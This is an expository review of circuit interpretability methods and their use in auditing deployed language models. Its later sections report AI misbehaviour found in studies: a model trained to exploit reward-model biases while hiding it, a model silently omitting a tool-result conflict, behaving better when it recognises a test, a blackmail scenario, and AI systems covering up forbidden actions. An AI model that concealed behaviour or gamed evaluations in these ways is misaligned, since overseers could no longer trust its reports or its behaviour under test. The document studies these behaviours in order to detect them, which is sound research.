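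In their main model, each of the 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency. If a neuron responds to a wave with phase φ, it writes a wave with phase 2φ. The combined output of the neurons with frequency k approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π, a and b are the inputs, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. The formula leaves out a factor that depends on a − b and comes close to zero for some pairs, for which the model compensates by using other frequencies.

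To bound the approximation error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The first half is linear, so they can treat it exactly. For |x|, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so a rectangle of width w centred on the neuron's phase has an error of at most w²/2. At one frequency in the main model, the phases are 0.054 apart on average. If they were evenly spaced, about 116 rectangles would have a total error of at most 0.17, which is 20% of the corresponding integral's average size of 0.85.

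The real phases are less regular, which loosens the bound, but Yip and colleagues still obtained informative bounds. The computation they need grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible inputs for a or b. Evaluating the MLP on all pairs, of which there are 3,481 here, would take far more computation as those numbers grew. They found the same structure in 150 other models. They bound the MLP's error rather than the whole model's accuracy.

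### Two explanations of the same networks

A second follow-up concerns a task for which researchers had disagreed about the algorithm networks use. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one equivalent to performing both in turn. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed a different algorithm, based on observing that each neuron responds almost equally to all the rearrangements in certain subsets, called cosets.

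Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks with one hidden layer and found that they represent a rearrangement by what it does to a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. If the weights followed this description exactly, the right answer would beat the next-best answer by the same margin on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so testing one pair would show whether the network is right on all of them.

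Real weights deviate from the description. The proof therefore constructs an idealised network that follows it exactly, then limits how much the real network's logits can differ. It counts a pair as correct if

lead in the idealised network > greatest possible loss of lead in the real one

For example, if the idealised lead is 5 and the real network can lose at most 3 of it, the right answer still leads by at least 2.

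This method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and took an average of 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 for brute force. For most of the others, the guarantee was close to 0%. The researchers found that many of those networks lacked part of the proposed structure, such as some of the required pairs of points. Among the 55 networks with no such fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore helped identify networks that the researchers did not yet understand.

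When Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a proof, the proof could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. This does not show that the explanation is false, because a person has to translate it into a proof, and a clumsy translation also gives a poor bound. The neurons did respond to cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed, and had the structure that Chughtai and colleagues reported, but neither observation determines how the neurons work together.

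Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this disagreement in *Evaluating Explanations* to argue that the field needs systematic criteria for choosing between explanations. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take several criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the group study, so this endorsement is not independent. The argument is still reasonable, because an explanation with no content cannot shorten a proof and an inaccurate one weakens the guarantee.

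### Circuits that match a network over a whole region

The proofs so far were written for particular tasks. Hadad and colleagues instead used a general-purpose *verifier*, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. To check a circuit, they placed a copy of it beside the full network, gave both the same input, and used the verifier to check whether their outputs could differ by more than a permitted error.

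Suppose a network computes x + ReLU(x − 1) and a proposed circuit computes only x. Their outputs agree at 0, ½ and 1, so a test on those three inputs would show no error. From 0 to 2, the outputs differ by as much as 1, so a verifier would not certify the circuit for that range if the permitted error were less than 1.

The researchers ran two versions of a greedy search that starts with the whole network and removes a component whenever the rest still passes a test. In one version, the test used sampled inputs. In the other, it required a proof for all images within a small distance of the given ones. The components were neurons for the handwritten-digit dataset and filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across the image) for the other datasets.

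| Images | Average size, sampled | Share that hold over the region | Average size, proved | Time for the proved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the region. All the circuits from the other search held throughout the region, by construction, and had at most about three more components on average. The main drawback of the guarantee is therefore the extra computing time.

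Hadad and colleagues also certified *patching robustness*, in which the image stays fixed while the components outside the circuit may take any values they could have on a region of other inputs. The proof covers a continuous range of replacement values, which addresses the problem that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation met this stricter condition in only 33–63% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. The certified circuits were about the same size as those found with zero or mean ablation.

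The same study distinguishes four meanings of "minimal" and illustrates them with a toy network that outputs the second of two input bits, x₁ and x₂. The network takes the exclusive-or of the outputs of six components. Component A outputs x₂, B and C each output x₁, D and E each output the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, and F always outputs 0.

- A, B, C, D and E together are *quasi-minimal*, because removing at least one of them, such as A, breaks the circuit.
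- A, B and C are *locally minimal*, because removing any one of them breaks it. Removing both B and C does not, since they cancel.
- B and D are *subset-minimal*, because no smaller selection from the two works.
- A alone is *cardinally minimal*, because no working circuit has fewer components.

Greedy search is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. This condition fails in the toy network, where A works alone but not with B. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must be robust to changes in both the input and the patched values, the patching region includes the input region, and activations from different inputs in that region can be freely combined.

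One way to find the smallest circuit is to look for *blocking sets*, groups of components whose removal always breaks the circuit. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, so the size of the smallest selection that does this is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would have met the conditions.

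### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A circuit can match a network over a region and still depend heavily on which examples the researcher collected. To address this, Anani and colleagues delete each example in the dataset with a probability of 60%, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the certified circuit if they can conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the search would select it more than 95% of the time. They certify it as outside the circuit if the search would leave it out more than 95% of the time. Otherwise, they make no decision about the component and leave it out.

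To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose someone replaces one example. The random deletion has a 60% chance of removing that example, and the search then runs on the same data as before. The replacement can therefore change how often the search selects a component by at most 40 percentage points. A component selected more than 95% of the time will still be selected more than 55% of the time, which is a majority.

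For more edits, let p be the probability of deleting each example and τ the required selection rate. The number of edits covered is

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. Covering five would require deleting about 89% of the examples each time, which is practical only with a large dataset. One statement of the theorem covers only *fewer* than r edits, which here would mean none, but the argument above does cover one. The guarantee protects the majority vote, not the 95% threshold. One edit could lower a component's selection rate from 96% to 56%, and someone who repeated the whole procedure would then make no decision about that component.

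Anani and colleagues tested the method on 100 classes of photographs, using standard image classifiers much larger than those of Hadad and colleagues. They measured how often a class's circuit, running alone, correctly identified photographs of that class. The best certified circuits scored 96%, compared with 86% for uncertified ones. On photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, they scored 94%, compared with 62% for uncertified circuits and 9% for the full network.

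The circuit in that last comparison is right ten times as often as the network, so it cannot be reproducing the network's behaviour. The score uses only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that gave the same answer to every photograph could score 100%. A high score therefore does not show that a circuit is faithful to the network. The stability guarantee still holds, but it concerns which components the search selects, and those need not be faithful.

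### What carries over to language transformers

The stability method should transfer most easily, because it treats the circuit search as a black box. Researchers could delete prompts instead of photographs and count how often the repeated searches select each attention head. A thousand runs of attribution patching would be feasible for many models, though a thousand edge-by-edge searches would not. Anani and colleagues leave language models to future work.

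Proofs over a region of inputs transfer less well to language models. Small changes to a photograph can produce other plausible photographs, but a small region around a token's embedding usually contains no other token. A proof for that region would cover inputs no user can type and leave out a prompt with one different word. Proofs about patched activations avoid this problem because activations are continuous in language models too. But attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, which makes it much harder to verify than simple layers in a small image classifier.

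*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) shows how much a model may have to change before a proof is feasible. The task is to close a string with the matching quotation mark. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, Somani could verify a circuit directly on all 128 inputs. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, Somani replaced the softmax and the MLPs' nonlinear function with versions that are easier to verify, removed the rescaling steps, and replaced the circuit's attention patterns with short programs based on the tokens and their positions. Somani then adjusted only the parameters that determine what the programmed heads read and write.

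The resulting circuit has three edges, from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to one programmed head in layer 7, and from that head to the logits. Somani's software verified four properties on 1,280 prompts in about 67 seconds. The circuit always chooses the right mark over the wrong one, changes to irrelevant content never alter its choice, each edge is necessary on some prompts, and the choice survives small changes to the final residual stream. The last property is the only one that covers infinitely many cases. The choice is safe from any change of up to

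(right logit − wrong logit) ÷ Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

in each coordinate, where u and v are the directions that determine the two logits. If the right mark leads by 2 and the sum is 100, every coordinate can change by almost 0.02. The smallest such limit across the 1,280 prompts was 0.015.

Somani turned to this approach after ordinary circuit searches repeatedly came close to perfect agreement and then failed on new prompts. On a similar task with brackets, one circuit was right on 247 of 256 new prompts, and another, found using more data, was right on 255. The first circuit to be right on every new prompt contained all 144 attention heads. On the quotation mark task, a circuit with 17 edges missed one prompt in 512. A proof over the same prompts would have revealed these failures, which an average score would have hidden.

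### Proved circuits with the wrong explanation

The full model in Somani's study doesn't depend on its verified circuit to close strings on most prompts. With both of the original programmed heads removed, it still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it had another route to the answer that existed before Somani installed the programs. The proof is correct about what the three-edge circuit does by itself, but it doesn't show that the circuit causes the full model's behaviour, and removing the circuit's head would not disable that behaviour.

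Stability can also mislead researchers about what a circuit detects. If a dataset consists of 100 photographs of dogs, all taken on grass, replacing any one of them leaves at least 99 with grass, so a component that detects grass could easily qualify for the certified circuit. The certificate would be valid even though the label "dog circuit" would be wrong. Researchers have to guard against this kind of mistake when they choose the data.

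An explanation of a circuit may also identify the right components but the wrong algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found many valid interpretations of single circuits in small networks. The group-operation networks are a more realistic case because researchers had published the rival explanations in good faith. Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network where that explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although failing them could have counted against it.

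Proofs can at least refute a stated algorithm. In another of Somani's experiments, a short program agreed with a circuit for quotation marks on every example used to choose the program. A solver then searched a larger, precisely defined set of inputs and found one on which the two disagreed. An explanation can be refuted this way only if it is precise enough to run, and many published descriptions of circuits are not.

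### How hard is it to find the best circuit?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the work required to find a circuit in an MLP grows with the MLP's size. One of their problems is to find at most u neurons that, on their own, give the same output as the whole network on a single input. An MLP with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, subsets of neurons, which is too many to try one by one.

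Many versions of the problem of finding circuits in a network have been proved *NP-hard*. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can solve every case of these in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Limiting the network to a few layers does not make the problem easy. For the hard versions, the proofs also rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the best circuit, and ones that let the user make the percentage error as small as they like.

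Weaker goals, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, are easier to reach. A researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove them from one end. The circuit works before any are removed and fails once all are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Binary search finds such a neuron among 4,096 in 12 checks. But the circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons, as the toy network showed.

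These results may not settle what is possible in practice. A problem can be NP-hard even if only some of its cases are hard, and those cases may be networks that nobody would train. Adolfi and colleagues chose worst-case analysis because researchers don't yet know what trained networks have in common that an algorithm could exploit. They also suggest that real problems are at least as hard as their analysis implies, since existing search methods often give inconsistent results. This is weak evidence, because a search method can fail on an easy problem. Choosing the smallest selection that meets every blocking set is also NP-hard, yet Hadad and colleagues could often do it with standard software. Their networks were small, so this doesn't show that the software would work for language models.

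Many uses of a circuit don't require the smallest one. An auditor can use a circuit with a few extra neurons, and can check a given circuit on a list of prompts just by running it. The hardness results matter most for claims that a circuit is the *smallest* explanation of a behaviour.

*Certifying* a function from examples means giving enough inputs and correct outputs to rule out every other function that the architecture could compute. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) proves that for some functions, a manageable number of examples is enough for one transformer architecture, but an exponential number can be necessary after adding a single attention head and a few dimensions to the residual stream. The theorem uses a simplified form of attention, which averages the positions with the highest score. It doesn't apply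 to an analyst who can read the weights, which is a good reason to base proofs on the weights.

### Would a weaker guarantee be enough?

Gross and colleagues suggest that replacing worst-case bounds with *heuristic guarantees* about typical cases may get around the problem of compounding errors. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* by Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), which proposes treating unexplained quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to, and then revising the estimate. In the example with four matrices, this would give an estimated error of about 181ε⁴ instead of a worst-case bound of 32,768ε⁴.

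A heuristic estimate would be most valuable for failures too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose a model fails only when two errors occur together, and each occurs on one input in 100,000. If the errors are independent, the model fails on one input in 10 billion. A million random tests would almost certainly find no failures, but they could measure how often each error occurs, and multiplying the two rates would give the failure rate. A worst-case proof would have to allow for the errors always occurring together, so its upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 100,000.

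In the same example, if the two errors do occur together, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of 100,000. There is reason to expect some dependence in a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together and one unusual input can disturb many components at once. An attacker could also search for inputs on which the errors reinforce each other.

Gross and colleagues propose this direction without testing it. Their own models would be a suitable place to test it, because brute force gives the exact accuracy, so researchers could check how often the heuristic estimates are wrong. For larger models, a heuristic estimate might be good enough to decide which components to investigate first, but not to guarantee that a model is safe against people trying to make it fail.

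## What can circuit evidence contribute to an audit of a deployed model?

People who audit a deployed model may want to explain something it did, find out whether it contains a particular mechanism, or establish that it contains no harmful mechanisms. A circuit can help with the first two even if researchers understand little else about the model. Ruling out a mechanism requires nearly complete coverage of the model, which no current method provides for a large language model.

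### Explaining, finding and ruling out

In the December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, imagines a model that puts a major security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The model might simply have been confused. Nanda argues that nobody will respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

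To explain this one action, an auditor only has to account for one transcript. The auditor can use an attribution graph to identify parts of the conversation that may have influenced the faulty code, then test them with interventions. To show that the model contains a mechanism for recognising monitoring code, the auditor needs one convincing example of it at work. Either conclusion could still be wrong if a different circuit explains the same evidence, but neither requires understanding the whole model.

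A claim that the model has no mechanism for sabotaging monitors covers all of its components and everything a user might type. The mechanism could lie in the part of the activations that learned features fail to reconstruct, or stay inactive until a particular phrase appears. The model could also have a second route to the same behaviour, as Somani's model for closing quotation marks did.

A calculation shows how differently the two results of a search should affect an auditor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a certain harmful mechanism. A search would find the mechanism 25% of the time if it were there, and would raise a false alarm 1% of the time if it were not. After a positive result, the probability that the mechanism exists is

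(0.1 × 0.25) ÷ (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 74%

After a negative result, it is

(0.1 × 0.75) ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 7.8%

So a search that misses most mechanisms can still provide strong evidence when it finds one, but finding nothing barely changes the original 10% probability. If the search found 90% of such mechanisms, a negative result would lower that probability to 1.1%. Auditors can measure this success rate on mechanisms they planted themselves, but mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find. Proofs avoid this problem, but only for the small models and stated sets of cases they cover.

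### Translating activations into text

The best-documented recent use of a model's internals in an audit did not begin with circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives the activation vector h from one token position and writes a description of it, at most about 500 tokens long. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both networks to make ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success as

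variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Both networks first learn from summaries of text written by another Claude model, which is typically enough to explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 60–80%.

Natural language autoencoders translate activations into text but do not identify circuits. A description may mention Texas, but it does not show which components wrote that information or which later ones use it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description. The verbaliser is a language model, so it could also infer things that the activation does not contain.

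The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so there is little sign that the two networks developed a private code. False statements are a more serious problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims by reading the text, but they cannot check claims about what the model believes in the same way.

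Interventions provide some evidence about those claims. The researchers edit a description, reconstruct vectors from the original and edited versions, and take the difference Δ. They then change the model's activation to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. In one experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting change, odd answers became much more common than they did with a random vector. The edit did not mention the desired answer, so it cannot have worked just by promoting a word.

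This is good evidence that the information affects the answer in that setting, but it does not show how. Makelov and colleagues found that a direction can change an answer even if the model does not normally use it. The behaviour was also brittle, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### Two puzzles in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

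Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt's most obvious cue, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model used it.

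A model that replied in the wrong language seemed to give too much weight to the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect, and later find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. An explanation of a model's action can therefore stop at its internals or go back to its training. A circuit would have shown in more detail how the model arrived at the wrong language, but the developers learned what to repair from the training examples.

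A circuit method was more useful in the other case. Auditors had noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising tool results. They gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 in advance and later looked back at that value. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model noticing the discrepancy, not planning to deceive anyone.

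An attribution graph supports the claim about where 491 came from. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool call, and they influenced the final answer more than the features for the tool's result did. The graph does not explain why the model left out the conflict, which is a separate behaviour from choosing the number. To strengthen the finding, auditors could inhibit the features for numbers ending in 91 and check whether the model then reports 492.

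### Detecting awareness of a test

Auditors also want to know whether a model realises they are testing it, because it may then behave better than it would with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the autoencoder to 50 random tokens from each response. They counted the model as aware of the evaluation if the description of any of those tokens indicated awareness. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never expressed suspicion in words.

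The 5% threshold comes from ordinary coding sessions, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The method flags a transcript if the description of any of 50 tokens indicates awareness, so small error rates per token add up. If one description in a thousand wrongly indicated awareness, and the errors were independent, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so they may not be errors in the usual sense.

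Better evidence comes from changing how much the situation resembles a test. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. More realistic prompts never raised it, though several of the reductions were small enough to be noise. The measure is therefore useful for comparing evaluations. However, in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words, so a low score does not show that the model believed the scenario was real.

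### Finding behaviours that researchers have planted

Researchers can measure whether a tool helps auditors by training a model to hide a behavior and asking auditors to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku from earlier work. It had been trained on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, that are supposedly shared by reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it did so.

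An AI agent then had to find out why the model behaved oddly. It could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any setting. It revealed features for individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

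This test was easier than a real audit in two ways. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The grader also used a rubric that the researchers had extended to credit evidence from the model's internals, though they calibrated it against 22 reports they had graded by hand.

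The benefit also depended on what else the agent could do. When it could search the pretraining data alone, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no advantage. The autoencoder also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found. None of the agents had a tool for tracing circuits, so the experiment did not test whether a circuit would have helped.

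Shone and Dunlap found readable neurons helpful for auditing fine-tuned models. These neurons offer a more direct link to circuits because they are parts of the model. If a neuron's description suggests an unexpected topic, the auditor can write prompts about that topic and see what the model does. The result of that test matters more than whether the description was exactly right.

Tools that succeed on fine-tuned models may work less well on deployed ones. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic can leave conspicuous traces in its activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning data removes most of these traces, so a behaviour that emerged from a varied mixture of data could be much harder to notice.

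### How much do researchers need to understand?

In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability researchers hoped that resolving superposition would lay the foundation for understanding whole networks. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described what might follow if they succeeded. Two leading teams have since moved away from full understanding as their main aim.

Google DeepMind's team explained its change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It now judges its work by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal, and recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt that improving their reconstruction scores had taught it little. Practical tests were more informative, and the results were often disappointing.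 For example, the team predicted that a classifier built on sparse features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

The team's main example of success is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misalignment, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. According to Nanda, they found the direction by comparing activations on prompts about being in a test with activations on prompts about talking to a real user, which did not require tracing a circuit.

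According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders work well when researchers do not know what is happening and need ideas, but simpler methods do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. An auditor trying to explain a strange action is often in the first situation, while one looking for a known mechanism is in the second. Nanda calls full reverse engineering to rule out deception a narrow way for interpretability to be useful. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

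One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world. Another answered that most progress comes from small improvements. The first argument gives some researchers good reason to keep pursuing full understanding, and the DeepMind team agrees that such work should not stop. But the argument is of little use to an auditor who has to report before a model's release.

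*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, that interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals but then have to compete with methods that skip it. Research then survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a real risk for the field, but auditors need the comparison, because a circuit has not helped them if prompting finds the same problem with less effort.

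In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the goal of fully understanding models. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what a model is doing, and that this understanding should carry over better when models change. Gao wants circuits to be both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful.

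Evidence that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour is especially valuable in an audit. If a harmful behaviour persists after researchers remove its supposed circuit, the model can produce it another way, and a repair that targets only that circuit will fail. Critics doubt that the full goal is achievable and ask what it would enable beyond debugging. The best circuits so far also come from weight-sparse models rather than deployed models. Even a necessary and sufficient circuit explains only one behaviour on the inputs tested. To rule out harmful mechanisms in general, researchers would need to account for behaviours that nobody has thought to look for. Gao's programme aims in that direction, whereas DeepMind's approach mostly sets the problem aside.

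*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research must be grounded in a model's actual behaviour and data.

Anthropic also announced a change in its interpretability team's priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI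 systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

These reasons show that tools for reading a model's internals are needed, but not that the tools are reliable. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in monitoring, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

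*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises natural language autoencoders in particular, because nobody can trace what produced a description and the verbaliser's account of the model's thoughts may be made up. Both points are correct. They matter most for monitoring, where a false description could hide a problem or raise a false alarm, and less when auditors use the descriptions as leads. Such descriptions led the auditors to suspect faulty training examples, and they confirmed the suspicion by finding the examples.

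### What an auditor could write today

The arithmetic case supports a sentence like this one:

In this transcript, an attribution graph traces the answer 491 mainly to a value the model computed before calling the tool, and partly to the tool's result.

This sentence names the method and the single transcript it covers. It makes no claim about motives, and it would remain true if other components also contributed. The auditor should publish it with the prompt, the set of learned features and the pruning settings, since other reasonable choices could produce a different graph. If inhibiting the early value made the model report the tool's answer on many similar problems, the auditor could make a broader claim about how the model handles them.

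The same evidence does not justify this sentence:

> The model does not deceive users about tool results, because we found the circuit that produces its answers and it contains no deception.

The inference generalizes from one transcript to every conversation, and it requires that a single circuit produce all the answers. A graph might lack a feature labelled "deception" because the dictionary never learned one, or because the relevant information is in an error node. The possible deception is the model's failure to mention the conflict, and the graph does not explain that omission.

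An auditor who has looked for deception and found none can still report the search. The report should list the transcripts and methods, and state how often those methods found deceptive mechanisms planted in similar models. Without that success rate, readers cannot tell how much the negative result should reassure them.
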